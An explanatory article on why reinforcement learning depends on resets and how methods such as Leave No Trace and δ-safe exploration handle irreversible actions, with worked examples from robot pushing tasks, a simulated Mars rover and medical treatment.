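# Resets and Irreversible Actions in Reinforcement Learning, from Robots to Patients

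## What a reset is and why learning machines depend on it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. The program takes an action, observes the result, receives a numerical score, and over many attempts shifts towards actions that bring higher scores. Researchers have used the method to master Go and Atari games and to teach robots to grasp, push and walk. In most of this work, they assume that someone or something puts the world back as it was after each attempt, which they call a reset. A game can be reset with a keystroke, and a technician can reset a laboratory robot by picking up whatever it dropped. No one can reset a patient who has received the wrong drug, and much of the research on safe learning is about what can replace resets when actions have permanent effects.

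### A robot arm that pushes a puck

Pushing a puck across a table is a standard exercise in the field. *Pusher*, a documentation page for the widely used software library Gymnasium, describes a simulated version in which a jointed arm has to move a small cylinder to a fixed goal. The learning system that chooses the movements is the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* counts whatever the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, including the arm's motors and joints.

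Twenty times per simulated second the agent receives the state of the environment, here a list of 23 numbers: the angles of seven joints, the speeds at which they turn, and the positions of the fingertip, the puck and the goal. It responds with an action, which consists of seven torques, one per joint, each between −2 and 2 newton metres. The environment then returns a reward, a single number that scores the step:

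reward = −(distance from puck to goal) − 0.5 × (distance from fingertip to puck) − 0.1 × (sum of the squared torques)

Every term is a penalty, so the best possible score is zero. If the puck is half a metre from the goal, the fingertip is 20 centimetres from the puck and each joint has a torque of 0.5, the score for the step is −0.5 − 0.1 − 0.175 = −0.775.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Learning means finding a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time, which can require accepting less reward now. For example, the arm may have to swing away from the puck to get behind it and push. To handle such trade-offs, many methods estimate a Q-value, the total future reward expected after taking a given action in a given state. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away has about 37% of the weight of an immediate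 one.

*Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2026) describes Q-learning, the classic method for estimating these values. After each step, the agent adds the reward it just received to the discounted value of the best action now available, then moves its old estimate part of the way towards that sum. Suppose the old estimate for a certain push is −30, and the push earns −0.775 and leads to a state whose best action has an estimated value of −28. With a discount factor of 0.99, the sum is −0.775 + 0.99 × (−28), or about −28.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, from −30 to −29.85.

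An update like this corrects one estimate slightly. A usable policy needs a great many updates covering all the situations that matter, so the agent has to face those situations repeatedly. The pusher repeats the task in episodes, each a single attempt lasting 100 steps, or five simulated seconds. The software then returns the arm to a neutral posture and drops the puck at a random spot in a rectangle of 30 by 40 centimetres, drawing again if the spot is within 17 centimetres of the goal. The probability rule for that draw is called the starting-state distribution. As *Finite Markov Decision Processes* puts it, the next episode "begins independently of how the previous one ended".

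### What a reset does for the learner

That independence lets the learner practice repeatedly, repairs the damage of failed attempts and makes attempts comparable. A substitute for a reset may do only one of these things.

An agent can need resets for practice even when nothing can go wrong. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017), the paper that proposed teaching a machine to do its own resetting, describes a simulated task in which a ball hangs below a cup and the agent earns a reward of 1 whenever the ball is inside. One agent trained without any resets. Once it had caught the ball, it had no reason to start over, because keeping the ball in the cup earned the maximum reward. It therefore got no more practice at catching, and it failed when the experimenters started it with the ball below the cup. Safety played no part in this result, since the task is fully reversible.

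Simulators can offer even better practice because they can return to any earlier moment, not just the start. An agent with this ability can go back to one state, repeat an action many times and average the outcomes, while an ordinary learner sees only one outcome. In *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning*, Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024) proved that such an agent can learn efficiently in a broad class of problems, assuming little more than that the correct Q-values are among the candidates it considers. Earlier guarantees for learners without such resets needed much stronger assumptions.

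Repairing the setup between attempts matters when one attempt can spoil the next. In Eysenbach and colleagues' version of the pusher task, the robot can knock the puck out of the arm's workspace. The episode continues when this happens, so the arm keeps moving with nothing to push. The agent learns nothing useful until a person or a simulator resets the task from outside, which is called a hard reset.

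*CRONOS* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much current robot software depends on resets. The researchers took OpenVLA, a large pre-trained model that turns camera images and written instructions into arm movements, and trained it further by reinforcement learning on simulated pick-and-place tasks. Its success rate was 65% with a scene reset every 80 steps, 37% with one every 320 steps, and zero with one every 2,560 steps. Objects drifted apart between resets, and some ended up off the table or out of reach, where no movement could earn a reward. The arm's posture also contributed to the decline. The arm began each task in whatever posture the last one had left it, whereas the model's pre-training had mostly started from a fixed pose. In a second model, returning only the arm to that pose recovered part of the loss.

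Resets also make it possible to compare policies fairly, which is the least visible of their three jobs. If one policy starts with the puck 20 centimetres from the goal and another with it 50 centimetres away, their scores are little evidence of which is better. Drawing the starts from the same distribution makes the average scores comparable, and the reset command in Gymnasium's *Env* accepts a seed, a number that reproduces the same random starts. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, ran into the problem on a real robot arm. Their policy for placing a cube in a tray succeeded the first time they ran it alone. The same policy then failed five times out of five in a continuous loop, because each attempt began wherever the last had left the arm. Wu and colleagues kept resets in their tests even where they had removed them from training, so that the scores would be comparable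 throughout.

### The price in a simulator, a laboratory and a hospital

In a simulator, a reset takes one line of code, so for years researchers could build and compare methods without asking where the resets would come from. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that some popular algorithms do not need episodes in principle, but that removing resets had made them fail on hard tasks. In *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021) built a set of simulated tasks to study learning with few resets. They found that both standard methods and existing methods designed for this setting struggled as outside help became rarer.

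Resets in laboratories take labour. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning via Subgoal Curricula* (2021) lists the usual arrangements: a person who resets the scene throughout training, a scripted routine for the robot, a second robot that tidies up after the first, or a purpose-built mechanical device. A robot collects no data while it waits for a person, and Eysenbach and colleagues consider this wait the real bottleneck for many tasks.

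Telrandhe and Sharma measured the human labour involved. Their home-built arm alternated between two tasks that undo each other, placing a cube in a tray and taking it out, so it needed a person only occasionally. People stepped in 11 times over 51 minutes of robot time. A reset that the system requested took 8.8 seconds, and one repair took 130 seconds. Human time was 2.3 seconds per success under one scheduling rule and 10.4 seconds under another, mostly because of cubes that the arm had knocked out of reach.

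Those sums are small because the arm did most of its own resetting. Wu and colleagues trained their models for 2.9 million steps, which makes about 36,000 resets at one every 80 steps. If a person did them all at 8.8 seconds each, a rough calculation suggests that putting the objects back would take nearly 90 hours for a single training run on simple tasks.

After a course of treatment, a doctor cannot return the patient to their exact state before it and try the alternative. A learning system can start again with the next patient, and with enough patients it can make some comparison between treatments, but this does not help a patient harmed by the first attempt. Mahajan and Seymour point out that severe injury or death can also rule out any further learning when it happens to the learner itself.

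The absence of a reset also changes which policy is best. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, imagine a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. A safe route takes 20 steps and earns 80 points. A direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, with a 1% chance on each trip that someone destroys the robot. The direct route averages 0.99 × 90, or about 89 points a trip, so it would be the right choice if a new robot appeared after every loss. A single robot with no replacement has about a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of surviving 100 direct trips, and by the 23rd trip its expected total is higher on the safe route. An agent that trains with free restarts and maximises its average score per trip will learn to take the direct route. Baumann and colleagues name medicine, finance and robotics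 as fields where the long-run outcome for the individual is what matters.

### Mistakes that allow no way back

An irreversible state is one from which no available sequence of actions leads back to a starting state. Whether a state is irreversible therefore depends on which actions are available. If a puck falls to the floor, out of a robot arm's reach, the arm can't retrieve it, but a person can return it to the table in seconds. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) gives the example of a robot helicopter, which cannot recover on its own after a crash. Its owner may be able to repair or replace it, but at much greater expense. A patient's death can't be reversed even with outside help.

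An ergodic environment has no such states: the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can repair any mistake. Moldovan and Abbeel describe it informally as one where "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". (The word has a related meaning in statistics, which Baumann and colleagues apply to rewards: a process is ergodic if the average over one very long run equals the average over many parallel runs. For resets, what matters is whether the agent can get back.)

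Standard exploration methods assume ergodicity because they give an agent a bonus for trying whatever is unfamiliar. They add this bonus because the agent has no direct evidence about actions it has never taken. R-MAX, for example, credits every poorly known action with an extra reward as large as the largest in the environment. The agent tries these actions until it knows them well, and the bonus disappears. This is sound if the agent can always return, because a bad discovery then wastes some time, and over a long enough run that loss becomes negligible compared with the later gains.

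But the bonus is just as large for an untried action that sends the helicopter into the ground. Moldovan and Abbeel observe that most physical systems would break before any reasonable amount of exploration was done, and that authors still tend to present ergodicity as a harmless technicality. People learn to fly model helicopters differently. A novice lifts the machine barely off the ground, sets it down, and repeats this a few times, staying low enough that it would land safely if the pilot switched it off.

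A better bonus would not solve the problem. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, reduce it to a choice between two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent has only one try, and nothing in its experience distinguishes the actions. No algorithm can guarantee a good result without another assumption or source of information. According to Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, theoretical work on reinforcement learning typically assumes either that no action has irreversible effects or that the agent starts afresh each episode. Under the first assumption, the agent can recover from a mistake by itself. Under the second, something outside the agent resets it. Neither assumption holds for a surgical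 robot, so it cannot safely try all possible behaviours.

### Four ways to do without a free reset

Eysenbach and colleagues train a second policy that restores the starting state and blocks actions it predicts it could not reverse. Moldovan and Abbeel let the agent explore only where its probability of being able to return is at least a level the user chooses. Plaut and colleagues have the agent ask a human mentor what to do whenever a situation looks unfamiliar. Other researchers, many of them in medicine, train the agent on records of past treatment and on simulators instead of on patients.

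These positions differ largely on questions of fact. Learning to undo works only if machines can learn reliable resets, which is still in doubt even for robots. In medicine, it would also require treatments that can reverse the harm from a bad decision. Restricted exploration and requests for help both depend on a person or machine detecting the danger before the fatal step. Records and simulators remove the risk from training, but records cover only the treatments that doctors chose to give, and a simulator is only as accurate as the knowledge used to build it. A policy that recommends something new must eventually be tried on a first patient, and the remaining dispute is over how, and on what evidence, this should be allowed.

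## Learning to undo: the Leave No Trace method

Resets are a burden mainly because a person has to do them, so an obvious remedy is to have the agent do its own. A robot arm that has pushed a puck to the goal can push it back to the start and try again. Han, Levine and Abbeel worked on this idea in *Learning Compound Multi-Step Controllers under Unknown Dynamics* (2015). Their system, according to Eysenbach and colleagues, learned a series of forward and reset policies for a complicated manipulation task and switched to a reset policy when the forward policy failed. Roboticists still use this arrangement. *SERL* (2024), a software suite for training real robots, includes a version in which one agent learns to move an object into a target bin while another learns to move it back.

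Switching to the reset policy after a failure works if that policy can repair the failure, but not once the puck is on the floor. Leave No Trace, which Eysenbach and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2018, switches earlier. Before every action, the program estimates how well the reset policy could get back to the starting state afterwards. If the estimate is too low, the agent does not take the action and the reset policy takes over.

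Leave No Trace is appealing because nobody has to list the dangers in advance. Engineers usually keep a learning robot out of trouble by attaching negative rewards to dangerous states and stepping in when it is about to do something harmful. Complicated tasks need more of these rules, and the rules need exceptions. Eysenbach and colleagues give the example that a robot should avoid hitting itself, except when clapping. An agent that has learned what it can undo has in effect learned such rules by itself, and the rules loosen as it becomes more skilful. A push towards the edge of the table is too risky while the reset policy can barely move the puck, but becomes harmless once the policy can fetch it from anywhere within reach.

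### Two policies that take turns

The forward policy and the reset policy share the same states and actions but have different rewards. The forward policy receives the ordinary task reward, while the reset policy receives a reward that is high in typical starting states. In the pusher task, for example, the forward reward includes a penalty for the distance between the puck and the goal, which the reset reward replaces with a penalty for the distance between the puck and its starting point. For simulated running robots, the reset reward depends on how far the robot is from its starting point and whether it is standing, with a penalty for effort.

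Each policy also has its own Q-values. The ones that matter for safety belong to the reset policy. Q_reset(s, a) is an estimate of the total reset reward that would follow if the agent took action *a* in state *s* and the reset policy then took control. Training repeats this loop:

1. The forward policy proposes an action.
2. The program compares Q_reset for that action with a threshold, Q_min. If the value is above the threshold, the agent takes the action and the program updates the forward policy with the result. If it is below, the agent does not take the action and the forward policy's turn ends. This is an early abort.
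3. Without an abort, the forward policy continues until it reaches the maximum number of steps for an episode.
4. The reset policy then acts for up to a full episode of its own, and the program updates it as it goes.
5. The program looks at where the last N reset attempts ended. If none of them ended in a state that counts as reset, it requests a hard reset. Otherwise the forward policy starts again from wherever the reset policy stopped.

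In symbols, the forward policy may use only the set of state-action pairs

E* = {(s, a) : Q_reset(s, a) > Q_min}

and a state is open to the agent if at least one action there passes the test. This set changes during training. A new reset policy cannot return from very far away, so aborts come early and it gets its first practice close to the starting state. As it improves, its estimates for nearby states rise above the threshold. The forward policy then gets further before the next abort, and the reset policy has to find its way back from further out.

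Both policies can learn from the same experience because Eysenbach and colleagues built the method on off-policy algorithms, which can learn from actions that a different policy chose. Each recorded step consists of a state, an action and the state that followed, and the program can score it with either reward. Pushing the puck five centimetres towards the goal, for example, is progress by the task reward but a setback by the reset reward. Sharing experience also matters for safety, because when the forward policy knocks the puck out of reach, the reset policy's estimate for that kind of push can fall, even though the reset policy never made the push.

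The last step includes a hard reset because early aborts are imperfect, especially at the beginning. Ideally the program would request one only in an irreversible state, but it can't confirm that no possible policy could get back. It can only observe that the current one has not. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore treat N failed attempts in a row as a sign of irreversibility. This test catches every irreversible state, but it can also flag a recoverable one if the reset policy is not yet good enough. Raising N gives the reset policy more chances and avoids some unnecessary hard resets, but an agent that is stuck then wastes more episodes before it gets one. They suggest choosing N according to how burdensome a hard reset is.

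The method also assumes that some policy can return to the start from at least one of the reachable states that earn the maximum reward. Catching a ball in a cup meets this assumption because the agent can tip the ball out again. Cracking an egg violates it because the agent cannot undo any successful attempt, so an agent with accurate estimates and a strict threshold would never crack one.

### What the reset value measures

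How much protection a threshold gives depends on what Q_reset means, which depends on the reset reward. The simplest choice is a reward of 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that Q_reset is then the probability that the reset will succeed. If the reset policy would recover the puck three times out of ten after a certain push, the value is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3, and with Q_min at 0.4 the agent does not make the push. The threshold therefore sets the acceptable risk, and 0.4 is fairly permissive, since it allows actions after which the reset has up to an estimated 60% chance of failing.

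This reading is strictly correct only if the reward comes once and later rewards count in full, but most algorithms discount later rewards. Kim, Park and colleagues (2022) worked out how discounting affects the probability in *Automating Reinforcement Learning with Example-based Resets*, a direct successor to Leave No Trace. If the reset policy is certain to reach the starting state after T steps and then stays there, the discounted probability is γ^T, where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99, that is 0.90 for a return in 10 steps, 0.50 for 69 steps and 0.10 for 229 steps.

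So a value of 0.5 can mean a reset that is certain to succeed but takes 69 steps, or an immediate reset that succeeds half the time. Combining speed and reliability in this way is convenient for someone who wants a robot to practise as much as possible, because slow resets also take time away from practice. It is less satisfactory as a measure of danger, because a slow reset is not necessarily an unreliable one.

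In the harder simulated tasks, Q_reset is an expected sum of discounted rewards rather than a probability. Eysenbach and colleagues gave the reset policy a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, which rises as the state gets closer to the starting state. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that earned 1 at every step forever would collect 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. The values therefore run from 0 to 100, and the usual threshold of 10 in these experiments doesn't mean a 10% chance of getting back.

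Some made-up numbers for the pusher illustrate the difference. One push leaves the puck within reach. The reset policy needs 60 steps to bring it back, earning 0.5 a step on the way and 1 a step afterward, so the value is 50 × (1 − 0.99⁶⁰) + 100 × 0.99⁶⁰, or about 77. Another push leaves the puck just out of reach, at a distance worth 0.2 a step. The arm can't bring it back, so the value is 0.2 × 100 = 20. A threshold of 10 would wrongly allow the second push, a threshold of 40 would separate the two cases correctly, and a threshold of 80 would block both.

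Someone therefore has to tune the threshold for each task, which Kim and colleagues consider a weakness of the method. Their own version does not use a reset reward. The program saves the state at the start of each episode as an example and learns to estimate the discounted probability of getting back to states like these. This puts the threshold on the same scale in every task, but they still had to do some tuning, using 0.1 for most tasks and 0.05 for two with episodes five times as long.

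Rewards of 0 and 1 keep the plain meaning of Q_reset, but they give the reset policy no feedback until it happens to succeed. Kim and colleagues tested Leave No Trace with both this kind of reward and a hand-made graded reward on a task in which a robot arm has to put a peg in a hole. The agent needed 251 hard resets with the graded reward and 7,175 with the reward of 0 or 1. Under the 0 or 1 reward, the forward policy got only 2.6% of the steps, compared with 72% under the graded reward, because the estimates of Q_reset stayed so low that the agent aborted almost at once.

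On another task, a walking robot near a cliff, the forward policy's share under the 0-or-1 reward was 0.1%, and the robot learned nothing. About 95% of its reset attempts still succeeded because it hardly ever left the starting state. A high rate of successful resets is therefore poor evidence on its own, since the easiest way to achieve one is to do nothing. These results also qualify the claim that the agent discovers its safety rules by itself, because hard tasks require a person to write a formula for how close each state is to the start, even though nobody has to specify the dangers.

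### Several estimates instead of one

The threshold matters most for actions the agent has never tried, where a learned estimate is least reliable. A neural network will produce a number for any action, even one unlike its training data, and the number may be far too high. Leave No Trace therefore trains a group of networks, called an ensemble, to estimate the same Q-values from different random initial settings. Their estimates tend to differ more where there is less data, so the spread is a rough measure of how uncertain the prediction is.

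Eysenbach and colleagues compared three rules for using these estimates to decide when to abort. Under the optimistic rule, the agent aborts only if all the estimates are below Q_min. Under the realist rule it aborts if their average is below Q_min, and under the pessimistic rule if any one of them is. Suppose three networks estimate the chance of a successful reset at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and Q_min is 0.4. The agent acts under the optimistic rule because the highest estimate is 0.9, and under the realist rule because the average is 0.57. It aborts under the pessimistic rule because the lowest is 0.2. If the agent acts, loses the puck and learns from the loss, the estimates might fall to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and from then on it would abort under all three rules.

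Leave No Trace predicted that optimism would lead to better exploration and more hard resets, and that pessimism would do the reverse. In a small grid, only the optimistic agent explored efficiently. The other two agents failed to solve the task when the threshold was high. A cautious agent avoids a square when its estimates for that square are low or uncertain, so it may never collect the data that would correct them.

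In the continuous tasks, where an agent steers a simulated robot with finely graded forces, the choice of rule made little difference to the number of hard resets or the final performance. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that most of the benefit comes simply from having several estimates, which makes predictions in new situations less biased. They also think learning may carry over better between neighbouring states in a continuous task than between squares of a grid.

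Leave No Trace varied the ensemble size from 1 to 50 networks on the pusher task. The agent with a single network failed to learn the task and still needed many hard resets. Larger ensembles reduced the number of hard resets slightly further without affecting the reward. The standard setting in the continuous tasks was 20 networks with the pessimistic rule.

### Experiments on a grid, a table and a cliff

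All the experiments were simulated. The simplest used a grid in which an agent moves from square to square and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. Some squares are traps that the agent cannot leave without a hard reset. Most of the early aborts happened beside the starting square, where the forward policy kept trying to step into a neighbouring trap.

A harder version had two goals, one of which the agent could not leave. Both gave the same task reward, so the forward policy had no reason to prefer either. Aborts repeatedly stopped the agent near the goal with no exit, so it finished at the other one. This small example shows that aborts can steer an agent away from an irreversible state even when the task reward does not.

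Eysenbach and colleagues then varied the threshold, Q_min. Raising it from 0 to 0.4 cut the median number of hard resets by 78% over ten random seeds, and the median number of steps needed to solve the task did not increase. A threshold of 0 should block almost nothing, so this roughly compares using early aborts with not using them.

On real equipment, caution could save time even if it did increase the number of steps needed to learn. A requested reset took 8.8 seconds on Telrandhe and Sharma's arm, long enough for the pusher to take 176 extra steps at 20 steps a second.

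For the continuous tasks, Eysenbach and colleagues ran each experiment with only five random seeds and reported the median over the seeds that solved the task. All five did in most experiments, but where one failed, excluding it makes the result look better. However, they did not tune the learning algorithm's settings for these tasks, so the results do not come from a search for the most favourable configuration.

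The ball-in-cup task tests whether a learned reset can provide the practice that the agent trained without resets never got. Leave No Trace rewarded the reset policy for returning the ball to where it hangs still below the cup. The forward policy therefore had to catch the ball repeatedly, and it learned to do so without any hard resets.

In the pusher task, Eysenbach and colleagues compared their method with standard training, which has a hard reset after every episode. The standard agent learned somewhat faster, but the Leave No Trace agent eventually reached the same reward with half as many hard resets.

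The largest gain came in a task called cliff cheetah, in which a simulated running robot earns reward for moving forward along a platform that ends in a drop after 14 metres. The Leave No Trace agent needed about a tenth of the hard resets and finished with a substantially higher reward. A fall does not end the episode, so an agent that goes over the edge spends the remaining steps at the bottom, where it can learn nothing useful. Early aborts let the agent spend that time practising on the platform instead. Making training safer usually slows learning, and it counts in the method's favour that this did not happen here.

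These comparisons are mainly evidence about labour. Standard training uses a hard reset after every episode, whether or not anything has gone wrong, so halving the number of hard resets does not necessarily halve the number of lost pucks. Eysenbach and colleagues provided better evidence about danger by changing only the threshold, Q_min. In both the pusher and cheetah tasks, lowering Q_min led to more hard resets, as expected if early aborts prevent accidents. With Q_min raised to 80, the pusher reached nearly the same reward with 33% fewer hard resets. Even this measure is indirect, because the program also requests a hard reset when a poor reset policy fails in a state that a better one could have escaped.

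Giving the reset policy more attempts also reduced hard resets. With one attempt on the pusher, the agent used 64% fewer hard resets than standard training would have. With four attempts, the number fell by a further factor of 2.5, to about 14 for every 100 in standard training, while the reward dropped by less than a quarter. (The 64% differs from the 50% in the main comparison, where the agent had two attempts, probably because the 50% counts the resets needed to reach a given reward and the 64% counts resets over the same amount of training.) On the cliff cheetah, more attempts cut hard resets almost to zero without changing the reward.

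### Learning a hard task by running it backwards

Leave No Trace also helped with the peg task in a way that has little to do with saving labour. Inserting a peg in a small hole is hard to learn by trial and error if the agent earns a reward only when the peg is in, because random movements almost never earn that reward. A person can place the peg in the hole to show the agent the goal, but that does not show it how to get there.

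Eysenbach and colleagues swapped the roles, so the episode starts with the peg in the hole, the forward policy learns to take it out, and the reset policy learns to put it back. At first the reset policy can insert the peg only from very close by, so an early abort stops the forward policy almost immediately and the reset policy begins with an easy problem. As the reset policy improves, the aborts happen further from the hole and the problem becomes harder. This gives the agent a curriculum of increasingly difficult exercises without anyone having to design it.

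Leave No Trace compares its agent with one trained on insertion alone, for which the peg was taken out of the hole after every episode. In the tests, both agents started with the peg outside the hole. The insertion-only agent never improved, while the Leave No Trace agent solved the task and needed almost no hard resets after about a million steps.

Other researchers had already built curricula that start at the goal and work outwards, but their method requires placing the agent in any chosen state, as a simulator can. In Leave No Trace, the forward policy sets the starting state by carrying the peg to where the next insertion begins. Getting a curriculum this way is perhaps the strongest reason to want a learned reset even where hard resets take no effort.

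The same task also shows that one direction can be much harder to learn than the other. When Kim and colleagues ran Leave No Trace with graded rewards on both versions, the agent needed 251 hard resets when its reset policy only had to pull the peg out, and 1,714 when it had to put the peg in. For many tasks, undoing is the harder direction to learn.

### Where the method falls short

The most serious limit, which Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge, is that the agent cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or one like it, and needed a hard reset. The agent estimates Q_reset from experience, so before the first fall, the only difference in the data between the last step on the platform and the step before it is that the agent has not tried the last one. An ensemble can flag that step as unfamiliar, but every new step is unfamiliar, and an agent that refused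 them all could not explore.

Early aborts thus reduce the number of accidents but do not eliminate them, and the agent learns its caution partly from the accidents that remain. This is acceptable when a line of code can undo a fall, but much less acceptable when the agent is choosing treatments for a patient.

An agent can still be in danger after it has learned where the edge is, because in a cliff task the forward reward keeps encouraging it to move towards the drop. Kim and colleagues found that in their version the forward policy sometimes got past the check and the agent fell. The number of hard resets mostly levelled off during training in their tasks without irreversible states, but it kept rising in the two cliff tasks.

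The method also treats all hard resets as equally bad. Eysenbach and colleagues contrast a robot that pushes a block out of its workspace with one that breaks a wine glass. With a reset reward of 0 or 1, both outcomes have a value of zero, so the same threshold applies to both. At a Q_min of 0.4, the agent would accept a 60% risk of either. They suggest assigning a penalty to each type of hard reset and including these penalties in the learning, but they did not test this. It would probably work for a short list of known accidents, but it would bring back some of the hand-written rules that the method was supposed to replace, since somebody would have to anticipate each type of accident and set its penalty.

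A real robot has to work out whether it has reset using only cameras and other noisy sensors. This difficulty did not arise in the experiments, because a simulator contains the exact position of every object and the program can compute how far the present state is from the starting state. In the continuous tasks, Eysenbach and colleagues counted a state as reset if its reset reward was above 0.7 out of 1. Xu, Verma and colleagues (2020) note in *Continual Learning of Control Primitives* that the method assumes access to the true rewards and to an infallible detector of completed resets. Later results have been mixed. Kim and colleagues trained their variant on two tasks with a real arm, but in simulated tests by Wu and colleagues, a learned reset modelled on Leave No Trace did no better than periodic resets.

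If the detector misses a successful reset, the program calls a person unnecessarily. If it reports a reset that has not happened, the next attempt begins from a bad state, and the reset policy learns that the actions leading there were safe. Eysenbach and colleagues end their paper by remarking that an agent has left no trace if nobody can distinguish the state where the forward policy started from the one where the reset policy ended. This is a reasonable standard for a puck on a table, because only its position matters and a camera can see that. A wine glass with a hairline crack would look undamaged to the camera but break the next time the robot picked it up.

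## Exploring only where a way back is assured

A Leave No Trace agent learns where a platform ends partly by falling off it. An agent can instead work out before each move whether it could still get back afterwards. Moldovan and Abbeel compare this to skiers who stay out of a valley because it has no lift. The skiers don't have to get stranded there first, but they do need to know where the lifts are. Agents that explore this way also need advance knowledge, and the methods differ mainly in how much they require.

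### A way home from wherever the agent is

An agent in an unfamiliar environment does not know exactly what its actions will do. Moldovan and Abbeel represent this uncertainty as a belief, which assigns a probability to each way the world might be. A rover's belief might assign an 80% chance that it can climb the slope ahead and a 20% chance that the slope is too steep. Each new observation changes the belief.

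They then define safety by imagining that someone recalls the agent at a random time. An exploration policy is δ-safe (delta-safe) if the agent could then get home with probability at least δ, a level that the user chooses. More exactly, there must be a return policy for which

Pr(the return policy reaches s₀ from S_T) ≥ δ

where s₀ is the home state, T is the time of the recall and S_T is the agent's state at that time. The probability covers bad luck on the way home as well as doubt about how the world works. For a robot helicopter, δ is the minimum chance of a safe landing whenever the operator ends the flight, perhaps because fuel is running low. A δ of 1 is too strict for most environments, since some unlucky sequence of events could nearly always break the machine.

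### Why a list of dangerous states is not enough

Safety has to be defined for policies, because labeling each state safe or unsafe and keeping the agent out of the unsafe ones, though simpler, doesn't work. Moldovan and Abbeel show this with a small example in which a safe policy and an unsafe one pass through the same state. A policy's safety depends on how often it takes a risk. Suppose a rope bridge breaks on 2% of crossings. An explorer who crosses once and comes back has a 96% chance of getting home, while one who makes 50 round trips has a 13% chance, although both visit the same places.

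The definition requires a single return policy that is good enough given everything the agent is unsure about, not just the existence of a way back. In another of the paper's examples, the agent can enter a state from which one of two routes leads home, but it does not know which. If the wrong route is a trap, the agent has only a 50% chance of getting back, even though a return route certainly exists.

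The most important mistake in practice is planning with an average of the possible worlds. Suppose a rover at the bottom of a pit assigns a 50% probability to its wheels being able to grip the slope. Averaging the two possibilities gives a model in which each attempt to climb out succeeds half the time, so the predicted chance of escaping within ten attempts is 99.9%. But the slope is the same on every attempt. If the first fails because the slope is too steep, the other nine will fail too, so the true chance of escaping is 50%.

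### A bound that a computer can calculate

Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can solve every case in a reasonable time as the problems grow. Moldovan and Abbeel proved this using a well-known kind of logic puzzle, which asks whether a set of true-or-false conditions can all hold at once. They showed how to turn any such puzzle into a map where the agent has some chance of getting home only if the puzzle has a solution, so a fast general test for safety would also solve the puzzles quickly.

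*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) describes an algorithm that alternates between enlarging the zone in which the agent can operate safely and reducing the uncertainty of its model. Finding the least uncertain model is also NP-hard, so the algorithm approximates it. It explored several classic control tasks without violating a constraint.

Moldovan and Abbeel avoid the exact calculation by using a lower bound on the chance of getting home. Their program plans with the average model after all, but subtracts a penalty for each action whose outcome is in doubt. If a move either always works or never works, and the agent believes with probability p that it works, the penalty is

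2p(1 − p)

The penalty is zero when the agent is sure either way and largest, at 0.5, when p is 0.5. Suppose the rover in the pit is 80% sure that it can climb the slope. In the average model, it is certain to get out eventually, after 1.25 attempts on average. Each attempt incurs a penalty of 0.32, for a total of 0.4, so the lower bound on its chance of getting out is 0.6, while the true chance is 0.8. The bound errs on the side of caution by doubling the risk of being stuck from 20% to 40%. Moldovan and Abbeel report the same doubling in one of their test grids, where one of five possible heights for an unseen square would block the way back.

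After every step, the program updates its belief and solves two planning problems. It finds the best way home from each state, then the most informative exploration policy for which the bound is at least δ. Any policy that passes is δ-safe, but the program rejects some safe policies too. The method works with most existing exploration bonuses, including that of R-MAX.

### A rover that explored more because it was careful

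Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method in a simulation of a rover on Mars. A real rover has to find its own way because communication with Earth is delayed by 16.6 minutes. The simulated terrain measured 2 by 1 kilometres and was divided into 20-metre squares. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only those of up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater it could not leave.

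The rover started with a rough height map from a camera in orbit, with one reading per metre of ground, accurate to about a quarter of a metre. It could measure nearby heights more precisely, and its exploration bonus rewarded it for doing so. The researchers measured how much its uncertainty about the terrain, expressed as entropy, fell over 15,000 steps.

| Exploration | Information gained | Planning time per step |
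|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |
| δ = 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| δ = 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| δ = 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |

The unrestricted rover soon got stuck in a crater, where it could see hardly anything new even though it had most of its steps left. The most cautious rover gained more than twice as much information because it avoided places it could not leave and so could keep exploring. Safety constraints also increased the share of the map that agents uncovered in randomly generated grids, so the difference was not just bad luck with one crater.

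Stricter safety requirements still reduced how much the rover learned. With δ at 0.70, it learned nearly five times as much as with δ at 0.98, and with δ at 1 it could not explore at all. However, a δ of 0.70 permits up to a 30% chance that the rover will be unable to return, which might be acceptable for a fleet of cheap rovers but probably not for the only one on the planet.

Another rover in the experiment planned with the average model and no penalty, and it did as badly as the unrestricted rover even with δ set to 0.98. A safety constraint is of little use if the calculation behind it treats uncertainty about the terrain as if it were randomness in the outcomes of the rover's moves.

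The guarantee is weaker than it may seem, because it applies to each plan separately and the program makes a new plan after every step. If an agent took the full 2% risk allowed on each of 50 plans, and the risks were independent, it would have only a 36% chance of avoiding disaster. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, warn that an agent with only a high probability of safety at each step will take a dangerous action if training lasts long enough. They argue that in fields such as health care, the guarantee has to cover the whole run.

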